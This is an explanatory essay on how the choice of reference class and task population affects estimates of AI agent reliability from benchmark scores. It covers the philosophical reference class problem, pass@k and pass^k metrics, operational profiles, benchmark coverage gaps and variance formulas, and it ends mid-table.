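# Choosing reference classes of models and tasks when estimating AI reliability from benchmarks

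## What a reference class is and why a benchmark score needs one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. An AI system's score is usually a frequency, the share of tasks it completed. People read the score as an estimate of reliability, meaning the probability that the system will succeed on a task drawn from the work they have in mind. To read it this way, they need a reference class, which is the set of cases they count the frequency over and then assign the new task to. The default reference class is the benchmark's own tasks, which is the wrong class for many readers of the score.

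Suppose an agent that fixes software attempts 100 tasks once each and completes 76. It completes 72 of the 80 short repairs but only 4 of the 20 long jobs, which touch many files. For a web shop that wants the agent only for short repairs, 90% is a better estimate than 76%. A bank that wants it only for long jobs should expect about 20%. The 76% score is accurate for a workload in which four in five tasks are short, but neither company has that workload.

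### The reference class problem

Logicians call the step from a frequency to a single case the statistical syllogism. A proportion p of the Fs are G, and this thing is an F, so the probability that this thing is G is p. F is the reference class. An air passenger reasons this way when they conclude that their flight will almost certainly land safely because nearly all flights do. But the same flight also belongs to the classes of flights by this make of aircraft, flights by this airline, and flights in this weather, and crash rates differ among those classes. Each class gives a syllogism of the same form but a different probability, so the form of the argument can't determine which class to use.

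In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an invented man, John Smith. Suppose that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, so the statistics give him very different prospects, although they don't contradict each other. The problem is fairly mild when one class sits inside another, because the narrower class refines the broader one. It is worse when classes only partly overlap. In another of Venn's invented cases, living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives, and Smith is a consumptive Englishman. These figures don't settle his case, because consumptive Englishmen might nearly all die there or nearly all recover. Settling it requires figures on consumptive Englishmen. An evaluator faces the same problem when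 an agent does well on Python tasks and badly on tasks with long error logs, and the job at hand is a Python task with a long error log.

Venn proposed using the class whose members resemble the case in as many respects as possible, provided the class is still large enough to give a stable average. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed much the same rule, which was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) explains that this rule is harder to apply than it sounds. Men over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. Taken to its limit, the rule also leads to a class with one member. An American court came close to that in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York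 airport with 427.7 grams of heroin after at least seven earlier smuggling trips. The court estimated his total by multiplying the one known amount by eight. A later ruling vacated that judgment for lack of specific evidence. The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, and critics asked why it used that class rather than all smugglers at the airport, or all Nigerian smugglers at any airport.

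Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, added a test for which features may define the class. Within a class A, a feature C is relevant to an outcome B when P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A), meaning that B occurs at a different frequency among members with C than in the class as a whole. Salmon advised dividing the class by every feature known to be relevant and by no others, because dividing by an irrelevant feature shrinks the sample without changing the frequency. This is why a mortality table leaves out hair color. For the invented agent, the test divides tasks by length but presumably not by the day of the week on which someone filed the bug.

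Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the problem affect the other common interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. His remedy was to treat conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as basic. On that view, a question about an agent's reliability is incomplete until someone names the tasks. This removes the puzzle about which of Smith's probabilities is the true one, but Hájek conceded that it leaves open which of them Smith should act on. An evaluator has the same kind of choice to make.

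### Narrow classes and broad ones

Venn and Reichenbach both ask for a class that resembles the case and also holds plenty of data, but a class that resembles the case more closely usually holds less data. The bank in the invented example could narrow its class twice, first to long jobs and then to long jobs in the programming language it uses. The standard error in the table is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of tasks. It is roughly how far the observed share tends to lie from the share the agent would reach over an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

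| Class (invented data) | Tasks | Completed | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 76 | 76% | 4 points |
| Long jobs | 20 | 4 | 20% | 9 points |
| Long jobs in the bank's language | 3 | 1 | 33% | 27 points |

The first narrowing moves the estimate by 56 points and adds 5 points of standard error, so the bank should clearly make it. The second moves the estimate by 13 points but leaves a standard error of 27 points. With three tasks, the only possible results are 0, 33, 67 and 100%, and the standard error formula is crude for so small a sample. The bank should therefore stop at long jobs. If it has good reason to think the language matters, it should pay for more tasks in that language before trusting the narrower figure.

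Venn's insurers did not have that last option. They could observe John Smith's year only once, whereas an agent can attempt the same task a hundred times, and an evaluator can write more tasks of a scarce kind. For AI systems the trade-off therefore depends partly on budget, but it remains because tasks that take an expert a week are expensive to write and mark. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can escape the trade-off in some settings, where a data set has very many cases and records very many features of each. Agent benchmarks hold far less data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, covering nine benchmarks with between 33 and 307 tasks each.

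### What the frequency depends on

Venn attached a condition to his averages that also applies to benchmarks. When a class mixes unlike members, its average carries over to a new group only if that group has the same mixture. The invented 76% is such an average, so it holds for anyone whose work is 80% short repairs and 20% long jobs, but it can be too high or too low for other users.

The frequency depends just as much on what attempted the tasks. A language model that fixes software works inside a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, keeps track of what has happened and turns its output into actions. The model together with its scaffold, tools, settings and computing budget is the system configuration, and a success rate measured with one configuration is primarily evidence about that configuration. Treating the rate as a fact about the model widens the reference class to include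 scaffolds that may be untested.

The reference class often includes other models too. In a paper on when scientists may rely on deep learning, Duede (2022) distinguishes the track record of deep learning in general from a specific model's record on data outside its training set, and argues that neither is enough to justify that reliance. Evaluators use other models' results for more modest purposes, such as judging how hard the items are. The US standards institute NIST did this with 22 models on three benchmarks.

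### Two meanings of reliability

"Reliability" also has a different technical meaning in psychometrics, the study of how tests measure people. There, a test is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. This property is better called score consistency to avoid confusion. An agent that fails every task on every run has a perfectly consistent score of zero, but no reliability in the sense of success frequency.

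Hardy and colleagues use the psychometric meaning of reliability. They express it as a coefficient between 0 and 1, calculated by dividing the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things compared by the sum of that variance and the variance that can disturb their order. The coefficient depends heavily on what is being compared. Over 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Score consistency therefore needs its own reference class, and a leaderboard that ranks complete systems very dependably may rank models poorly. Even a coefficient of 0.99 doesn't show how often the top system succeeds, because all the systems in the ranking could fail most of their tasks.

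### Notation, and one agent with two reliabilities

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a notation that keeps the pieces apart. Write x for a task, including its context. Write ρ(x) for the probability that the agent completes x in a single attempt, with the configuration and the marking rule held fixed. For a given task ρ(x) is a fixed number, usually unknown. Repeated attempts vary in outcome, and their success rate estimates ρ(x). Write P for the task population: all the tasks that the reliability claim is about, each with a weight for how often it counts. Reliability is then the mean of ρ over P:

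R = Σ P(x) · ρ(x)

ρ comes from the agent's performance and P from the person making the claim. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a population of just two tasks. The agent completes the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, and the first comes up 75% of the time. Its reliability is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Now swap the weights, so that the second task comes up 75% of the time. The same agent, with the same two success probabilities, has a reliability of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65.

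A benchmark that contained each task once, equally weighted, would give a figure of 0.5, which is 15 points off for both users. Running each task a thousand times would reduce the standard error to below one point but leave the estimate just as far from the correct figures of 0.35 and 0.65. Milletarì and Kundu point out that, in general, more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

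The choice of P matters only to the extent that ρ differs between tasks. With equal weights, an agent with ρ = 0.5 on every task has a reliability of 0.5, and so does an agent with ρ = 1 on half the tasks and ρ = 0 on the rest. For the first agent, no choice of tasks changes the estimate, so the whole benchmark is homogeneous in Salmon's sense. For the second, a user who can tell the two halves apart can expect the agent to succeed on every task in one half and fail on every task in the other.

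Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that separates these two agents. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. With enough attempts, the first agent scores close to 0 and the second scores 1. They use "reliability" more broadly than success frequency, to cover whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, withstands small disturbances, can recognize when it is likely to fail, and limits the damage from its failures. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements on these measures. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know these things in addition to R, which does not measure them.

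### The order of the decisions

An evaluator has to specify the task population first, because the mean of ρ is undefined without it. This means stating which tasks the claim covers, how much weight each task gets, and whether the score is meant to estimate success on the benchmark's own items, on a larger set of similar items, or in actual use. NIST notes that defining the measure of accuracy explicitly makes both the result and its uncertainty clearer. The evaluator also has to specify the system configuration at this stage, because ρ changes with it.

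The evaluator next estimates the mean of ρ over the chosen tasks, with a realistic margin of error. Where success varies strongly with difficulty or length, the evaluator then splits the tasks into groups, as far as their number allows. After that, the evaluator can bring in other models, either to compare with one system's result or to predict how a model with few results of its own will perform. Someone then has to check the estimate against real use. Higher reliability claims need more evidence. A few hundred tasks can support a claim of about 70%, but they cannot distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, since at either level the most likely number of failures is zero. The published result should state the task population, the configuration and any comparison models, so that the shop and the bank can each work out whether the number applies to them.

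## Choosing the population of tasks

The choice of a task population starts from the conclusion someone wants to draw. Suppose an insurer plans to let an AI assistant answer customers' emails about their claims, and the supplier reports that the assistant scored 84% on a benchmark of 200 insurance questions. That score could be evidence for three different conclusions, only one of which matters to the insurer.

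### Three targets for one score

NIST defined two possible targets in its report AI 800-3 (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected success rate on the fixed set of items in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected success rate on the wider population of items like those in the benchmark. A third target is the deployment success rate, the system's success rate on tasks as they arise in use.

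Suppose the supplier correctly reports that the assistant scores 84% on the benchmark. The same writers could have produced thousands of other questions from the same policy documents, and the assistant would answer 81% of all those correctly. About 60% of the insurer's emails resemble such questions, and the assistant also answers 81% of these emails correctly. The other 40% include photographs or scanned letters, which the benchmark leaves out, and it answers only 55% of them correctly. Its success rate in deployment is therefore 0.6 × 81% + 0.4 × 55%, or about 71%, which is 13 points below its benchmark score.

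Benchmark accuracy is enough for a supplier checking whether an update broke anything, since both versions are tested on the same items and only the difference matters. A researcher who writes that a model can answer graduate-level science questions is making a claim about generalized accuracy, because readers aren't interested in the benchmark's particular questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, since estimates of generalized accuracy include added uncertainty from the choice of benchmark items. The insurer needs the deployment success rate to decide whether replies can be sent unchecked.

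### What counts as success

A task population supports a reliability claim only when paired with a standard of success on each task, including a marking rule. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 24 cases in which a system did well on a benchmark's measure but failed at what mattered in use. In one, the measure was code coverage (the share of a program that a set of tests runs), which substantially overstated how well machine-written tests found faults. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how common they are. But it gives the insurer a reason to mark a reply on whether it settles the customer's question rather than on how closely it resembles a reference answer.

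The other part is the number of attempts. pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and its average over the population is the reliability R defined earlier. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at the same task succeeds. pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for agents in jobs such as customer service, is the probability that all k succeed. In the same notation as R:

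pass@k = Σ P(x) · [1 − (1 − ρ(x))^k]

pass^k = Σ P(x) · ρ(x)^k

Two invented agents with the same average show how far these can come apart.

| Agent (invented) | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.9 on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always completes nine tasks in ten, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 can therefore be anywhere between 43% and 90%, depending on how the agent's successes are spread over the tasks. Only repeated attempts at the same tasks can narrow that range.

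pass@k suits work in which something cheap can pick out the successful attempt, as automatic tests often can for code. pass^k suits requests that keep coming back, such as a question that the insurer's customers send every day in nearly the same words. It does not give the chance of getting through eight different emails without an error. If the emails are independent draws from the population, that chance is 0.9^8, or 43%, for both agents in the table.

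To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs each task n times and looks at every possible set of k runs. Ten runs give 120 possible sets of three. If an agent succeeds in 5 of the 10 runs, 10 of those sets contain only successes and 10 contain only failures. The estimate for that task is therefore 10/120, or about 8%, for pass^3 and 110/120, or about 92%, for pass@3. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an agent with no successes in n runs gets an estimate of zero with an apparent standard error of zero, although its true probability of success may well be above zero. They add that pass@k describes only the present system and does not predict or set a limit on what it could do after further training.

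The choice of measure changes how current models rank. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had the highest pass@20 (93.89%) but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a low pass^k alongside a high pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance in how a run unfolds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 (58.31%) but second on pass^20 (46.89%), just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (47.53%). An agent with a 58% chance of success on every task would have a pass^20 close to zero, so Astra must complete some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The pass^20 figures are somewhat generous because they are calculated by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes and one failure still contributes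 0.36.

### Four candidate populations

The narrowest candidate population is the set of benchmark items. Anyone can inspect it, and two systems can attempt exactly the same tasks. For some jobs it may be the whole population, for instance if a department sends only forty standard letters and the benchmark contains all forty. For any other job, success on the items is only indirect evidence of reliability.

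Widening the population from the benchmark's items to similar tasks requires a rule for what counts as similar. If a program generated the items from templates, or if writers drew topics at random from a syllabus, the wider population is everything that procedure could produce. Many benchmarks have no such procedure, and their items are the ones that contributors thought of and reviewers accepted. Nobody can list or sample the wider population in that case, so any estimate of generalized accuracy depends on the assumption that the items behave like a random draw from some undefined population.

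Software engineers have long preferred the third candidate, tasks in use. They describe these tasks with an operational profile, which is the distribution of tasks a system is given in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits the idea to a 1993 paper by Musa. With such profiles, the web shop and the bank from the first example would get separate estimates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A simple weighted average gives an expected score of about 84% for a user with four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, and about 62% for a user with the reverse mixture.

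*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that the profile has to contain frequencies. An autonomous vehicle's profile, for example, needs the probabilities of possible road situations as well as a list of them. A language model's profile may have to cover combinations of intent, language, user expertise, conversation history and document type, which is much more to count. The GPT-4o evaluation used illustrative mixtures because nobody had measured the real ones.

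The last candidate is the set of all possible inputs. A guarantee that held for every input would hold for every user, so nobody would have to guess how people will use the system. This set is also a natural standard when an attacker chooses the inputs. But it works badly for an average success rate, because the average still needs weights, and with equal weights it would mostly reflect performance on nonsense that no user will ever send.

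### Buijsman's argument for a local range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has used AI systems to argue that reliability must refer to a local range of inputs. He starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. He imagines a user who can't see an image and believes what a computer vision system reports about it. Whether the user's belief is justified depends on how often the system is right, and that depends on which inputs are counted.

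Buijsman argues that virtually every machine learning system is unreliable when judged over all possible inputs. Many possible images contain only static, and a typical system has no way to answer "nonsense". Systems can also fail on realistic photographs. In a 2019 experiment, a model recognized vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Yet people can surely gain justified beliefs from such systems in situations where the systems work well. If so, what matters is reliability over a narrower range of inputs. His examples are old, but more recent systems are similarly uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI jagged and finds that performance depends heavily on the specific examples and prompts in the test.

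A critic could accept the examples but put the restriction in the description of the process. The process might be "believing the system about ordinary photographs" rather than just "believing the system", and this narrower process is reliable over everything it covers. This proposal faces what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that any single act of belief belongs to many types of process, broad and narrow, with different success rates, just as Venn's John Smith belonged to many classes.

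Most rules that philosophers have proposed for picking the type of process depend on the believer's evidence, the steps of their thinking, or how people ordinarily describe what the believer is doing. Buijsman replies that the user in his case sees only the output and reacts to every output in the same way, so these rules put good and bad inputs into one type. James Beebe's rule allows narrower types because it divides a process by every statistically relevant feature, much as Salmon divided reference classes. But the dividing has no natural end, and if it continues far enough, each type contains only successes or only failures. For example, someone who adds two numbers when they should multiply them gets 2 × 2 right and every other pair of positive whole numbers wrong. The type "adding when both numbers are 2" is therefore perfectly reliable.

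It makes little difference to an evaluator whether the restriction belongs to the process or to the range, since someone has to state which inputs count either way. The multiplication example is more useful for showing why the evaluator must choose those inputs on grounds other than where the system succeeded, preferably before seeing the results.

Deciding which tasks belong in the population is harder. Buijsman considers using the training data, the designers' intentions or normal use, and finds a problem with each. Training data often omit perfectly normal cases. Designers' intentions can be too ambitious or too modest, and may have been too modest for the language model GPT-3, which handled more kinds of task than its designers expected. Normal use can include groups for which a system performs very differently. In 2018, researchers found that systems for classifying gender from photographs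 were right about 99% of the time for white men and as little as 65.3% of the time for the worst-served group, so an average over all normal faces describes neither group. Buijsman instead proposes counting inputs that differ from the actual one only in plausible ways, and for which the system gives, or should have given, a similar output. Someone judging whether a system's report of a hammer is reliable would therefore count the hammers it missed as well as its false alarms. The range of inputs must also be wide enough that success isn't luck. He gives no rule for how wide, and concedes that this is a balancing act.

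By design, the proposal does not account for how often each input occurs in use. That suits a person who has a single output and wants to know about similar cases. The insurer is deciding about a year of emails, so it also needs the frequencies.

### Building the population

To sample from the population of tasks in use, an evaluator needs a sampling frame, which is the list or procedure they draw tasks from. The best starting point is usually a log of what people have asked the system, or a similar one, to do. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how to turn a log into an operational profile. The evaluator first decides what counts as one task, then uses features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and whether evidence is available, to divide the tasks into non-overlapping groups whose members are about equally hard. The share of logged tasks in each group estimates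 that group's weight in the profile.

When the log is short, the estimated weights depend on what the evaluator assumed beforehand. The paper therefore uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range of weights instead of a single one. If m of M logged tasks fall into a group and the prior assumption counts for as much as s tasks, the group's expected share lies between m/(M+s) and (m+s)/(M+s). If 2 of the insurer's first 10 emails concern disputed claims and s is 2, the share of disputes lies between 17% and 33%. If the assistant handles 90% of routine emails and 50% of disputes correctly, its overall success rate lies between 77% and 83%. With 20 disputes in 100 emails, that range narrows to between 81% and 82%. These ranges don't include ordinary sampling error.

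In usage logs, a small share of tasks tends to account for a large share of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) used a data set in which Anthropic had matched over four million prompts to occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent of the 35,014 tasks made up just over half of all prompts, and the top 500 made up just under 80%. An evaluator can thus represent half of such a workload with 100 task types, but about a fifth of the prompts are spread over more than 34,000 others. Miller and Tang also suggest that developers go back and forth with an AI system many times over one job, so counting prompts may give programming more weight than counting jobs would.

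A log is also incomplete. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* mentions sparse groups, privacy limits and selective user feedback. People rarely ask for things they believe the system can't do, so the log contains few of those tasks. It also goes out of date as people's prompts change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a million real prompts to study how the mixture varies over time, between user groups and across regions.

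Upgrading a model can change the mix of tasks that users send it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) compares two ways of measuring an upgrade, which are to run both models on the prompts that people wrote for the old one, or to run each model on the prompts that people write for it. The two can give opposite results. In an invented example, the old model completes 80% of simple tasks and 40% of hard ones, and users send it nine simple tasks for every hard one, so its success rate is 76%. The new model completes 85% and 60%, which gives 82.5% on the same prompts. But once users notice the improvement, half of the tasks they send are hard, and the success rate drops to 72.5% even though the new model is better at both kinds of task. The paper shows that the two comparisons must favor the same model if the difference on the old prompts is large enough, or if users change their prompts little enough.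 An evaluator who predicts a deployment success rate from old logs is assuming the second condition.

Lists of occupational tasks can include work that nobody yet gives to an AI system. The usual source is O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used it to identify 5,806 computer-related tasks in 743 occupations, then weighted the occupations by employment or total wages. Those weights describe the labor market, so they would be wrong for the insurer, because the mix of emails its customers send doesn't follow a national average.

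For a new product there may be no log or suitable list, so the evaluator has to ask people who know the work. A sensible procedure is to have several of them independently divide the expected tasks into groups and estimate the lowest and highest plausible share for each. The evaluator then calculates the success rate at both ends of these ranges. If the assistant is good enough at both, nobody has to settle the exact weights. If it is good enough at only one, the insurer should run a small trial and collect a log before deciding. Either way, the published claim should state that the weights are opinions.

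### How filters distort the sample

Even with a good frame, benchmark builders discard many candidate tasks, often because a program can't mark the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that agent benchmarks favor fields in which instructions are easy to write down and results are easy to verify. They infer this from the pattern of coverage, but many benchmark builders are programmers, which might explain much of the same pattern. Whatever the cause, if a benchmark leaves out a whole kind of task, such as calming an angry customer, no choice of weights can repair the estimate, because the benchmark provides no success rate for that kind of task.

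Benchmarks usually include only a few of the tasks that are expensive to write and mark. Suppose that half of a company's tasks are short and half are long, and that a short one costs $100 to write and mark while a long one costs $5,000. With $60,000, a benchmark builder might buy 100 short tasks and 10 long ones. An agent that completes 90% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones would score 84% on the benchmark but complete only 55% of the company's tasks. Giving the short and long groups equal weight corrects the estimate to 55%, but it is still imprecise because it relies on only ten long tasks.

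Some builders also try candidate tasks on current models and keep only those that the models fail. This keeps the benchmark hard enough to separate strong systems, but it selects tasks by their outcome. If a model completes 800 of 1,000 candidates, the builder keeps the other 200. A second model that completes the same 800 tasks and 50 of the other 200 succeeds on 85% of the original population but scores 25% on the benchmark.

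Chance alone can produce a similar effect. If the first model had a 0.8 probability of completing each candidate task, the 200 it failed are no harder than the rest, and it will complete about 160 of them on a second try. Compared with its original score of zero on those tasks, this looks like a large improvement, even though the model hasn't changed. Weighting tasks by length or field doesn't help, because the builder kept only the failures within every length and field. Publishing each model's success rate on the full set of candidates and keeping a random sample of the discarded ones would help.

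### Benchmark content compared with actual use

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared what benchmarks contain with what people do, and the size of the gap depends on whose work the benchmarks are compared with. Miller and Tang took the 100 most frequent tasks in the Claude data and classified them by hand under six capabilities, which they had drawn from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of this usage, reviewing work to 58.9%, and data structuring to 4.0%, with overlaps. The benchmarks that AI companies reported for their models covered three of the six capabilities. A wider search found tests for a fourth, creating original text, but no widely adopted test for reviewing work or data structuring. Part of this gap comes from the method, because Miller and Tang counted fixing existing software as both technical assistance and reviewing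 work but assigned each benchmark only to the capability it tests most directly. A benchmark of software repairs therefore could not count as a test of reviewing.

Wang and colleagues compared agent benchmarks with the whole US labor market. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to fields of work and to skills. In a check of 90 examples, agreement between the model and two human annotators was about 90%. The benchmarks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, made up 0.3%.

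By that standard, benchmarks contain far too much programming. The excess looks much smaller when benchmarks are compared with what people send to Claude, where technical help is the most common need. An official studying effects on jobs has reason to prefer the first comparison, and a company that sells a coding assistant would want something closer to the second. The insurer can't rely on either comparison, but either could give it a reason to check whether a benchmark includes any correspondence.

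Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, compared benchmark tasks with conversations in which users upload images. They labeled 42,617 Microsoft Copilot sessions from August and September 2024 and 866 tasks from published benchmarks by the capabilities each required. For each pair of capabilities, they divided its share of benchmark tasks by its share of sessions. A ratio of 1 means that the pair is equally common in both.

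| Pair of capabilities | Share of sessions | Share of benchmark tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 25.2% | 3.12 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 9.8% | 1.26 |
| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and text generation | 8.4% | 1.8% | 0.22 |
| Code generation and recognition | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.09 |

Knowledge with text generation, the most frequent pair in actual use, is among the less tested pairs. Benchmark tasks of this kind typically require only a short answer, while users want a complete report or policy. Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis on 23,413 ChatGPT sessions and report that the findings held. But both sets of sessions are considerably older than the newest benchmarks in the comparison, and the Copilot sample excludes business and educational accounts, so the ratios could differ for office work in 2026.

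Even within such categories, which are still broad, coverage varies a lot. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted how often ten benchmarks activated each concept that an analysis tool had identified inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Most concepts had low coverage, while discussion of English Premier League football was among the ten best covered.

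*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that lets practitioners inspect how well existing benchmarks cover their own uses. The user describes a use in ordinary language. A language model writes three sample test questions for it, the tool finds the most similar items in more than 20 benchmark suites, and a second model call removes the clearly irrelevant ones. Ten practitioners made 4,260 judgments of the results for 71 uses. Their average relevance ratings were close to an automatic judge's in most groups of uses, but for uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, they averaged 0.58 against the judge's 0.88. The practitioners also agreed only weakly with one another about relevance.

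To measure coverage, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and varied one feature of each. For writing a function in Python, the automatic judge rated 87% of the retrieved items as relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java, and 10% for Go. A team that works in Go would learn little from a coding score based on such items. Relevance varied less for stories, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. These percentages do not show how many suitable items exist in total. A plain keyword search showed the same trends, so the search method probably did not create them.

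Two sets of items that practitioners accept as relevant to the same use can still differ on which model ranks best. For each of several uses, Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on an established benchmark and again on items that their tool had retrieved. The two rankings largely matched for some uses, but for questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on items that required completing a passage. In other cases the two sources tested different abilities under the same name. For "solving puzzles", one source's items involved counting colored objects on a desk, and the other's involved helping a beginner with a crossword. So an evaluator can't identify the task population from the name of a skill, and has to read the items.

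## Estimating success over the chosen tasks

After choosing the task population, an evaluator needs to estimate the average of ρ over it from a limited number of tasks and attempts. The estimate depends partly on luck, because the benchmark's tasks may be easier or harder than those in the population as a whole, and the agent may do better or worse than usual on them.

A hypothetical agent takes a benchmark of 400 tasks, of which 200 are short, 120 medium and 80 long. Its probability of completing each task is 0.9 for short tasks, 0.6 for medium tasks and 0.2 for long tasks. Its average success probability over the benchmark is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67.

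### The variance of a mean pass rate

Suppose an evaluator runs each of M tasks N times, calculates the pass rate for each task, and averages the M pass rates. A single attempt at a task with success probability ρ has variance ρ(1−ρ), so the pass rate over N independent attempts has variance ρ(1−ρ)/N. The variance of the average over M tasks is the mean of these variances divided by M, which is E[ρ(1−ρ)]/(NM), where E means the average over tasks.

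Now suppose the evaluator drew the M tasks at random from a larger population. Even with unlimited attempts, the average of the M values of ρ would change from one draw of tasks to the next. If τ² is the variance of ρ across the population, the average of M independent draws has variance τ²/M. The law of total variance allows the evaluator to add the two parts:

Var(mean pass rate) = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

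The standard error is the square root of this. More tasks shrink both terms, but more attempts shrink only the second, because N doesn't appear in the first. When the benchmark itself is the target, the first term drops out, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks and only the outcomes of the attempts could change.

For the invented agent, τ² is 0.072 and E[ρ(1−ρ)] is 0.149.

| Attempts per task | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
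|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Unlimited | 0.013 | 0 |

Ten attempts at each of 400 tasks make 4,000 runs. Spreading those runs over 4,000 different tasks would reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy to 0.007. An evaluator who has only 400 tasks but treats the 4,000 runs as independent will also calculate 0.007, half the correct figure. Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate this mistake on simulated data with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025.

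In practice the evaluator doesn't know ρ and has to estimate both terms from the results. For generalized accuracy, they can divide the standard deviation of the tasks' observed pass rates by √M, which includes both kinds of luck. For benchmark accuracy, they average p(1−p)/(N−1) over the tasks, where p is a task's observed pass rate, then divide by M and take the square root. This requires at least two attempts per task. With only one, the evaluator can't tell a hard task from an unlucky attempt, and the usual formula √(p(1−p)/M), where p is now the pass rate over all tasks, gives 0.024 for the invented agent whether they are estimating generalized or benchmark accuracy.

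Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that when ρ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt at each question removes a third of the variance in the estimate of generalized accuracy. Four attempts remove half, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. Repeated attempts also give a success rate for each question, which Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, use to help find errors in a benchmark.

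Miller advises against removing the second term by lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. For example, ρ might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every ρ becomes 0 or 1. The second term vanishes, but τ² triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt stays the same, and further attempts can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature also means that the evaluator is measuring a different system configuration.

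Using a language model to mark the answers adds another source of error, because the judge may consistently score one system more generously than another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding judges reduces this error, and adding items does not.

### Reweighting the same results

The figure of 0.67 applies to a workload with the benchmark's mixture of tasks. For a different mixture, the evaluator keeps each stratum's success rate but weights it by the stratum's share of that workload instead of its share of the benchmark. If w is the stratum's share of the workload, p its observed success rate and n its number of benchmark tasks, the estimate is Σ w·p. With one attempt per task, its standard error is √(Σ w²·p(1−p)/n).

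| Workload (invented) | Short | Medium | Long | Estimated success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the benchmark | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.019 |
| Mostly long tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.026 |
| Mostly short tasks | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.018 |

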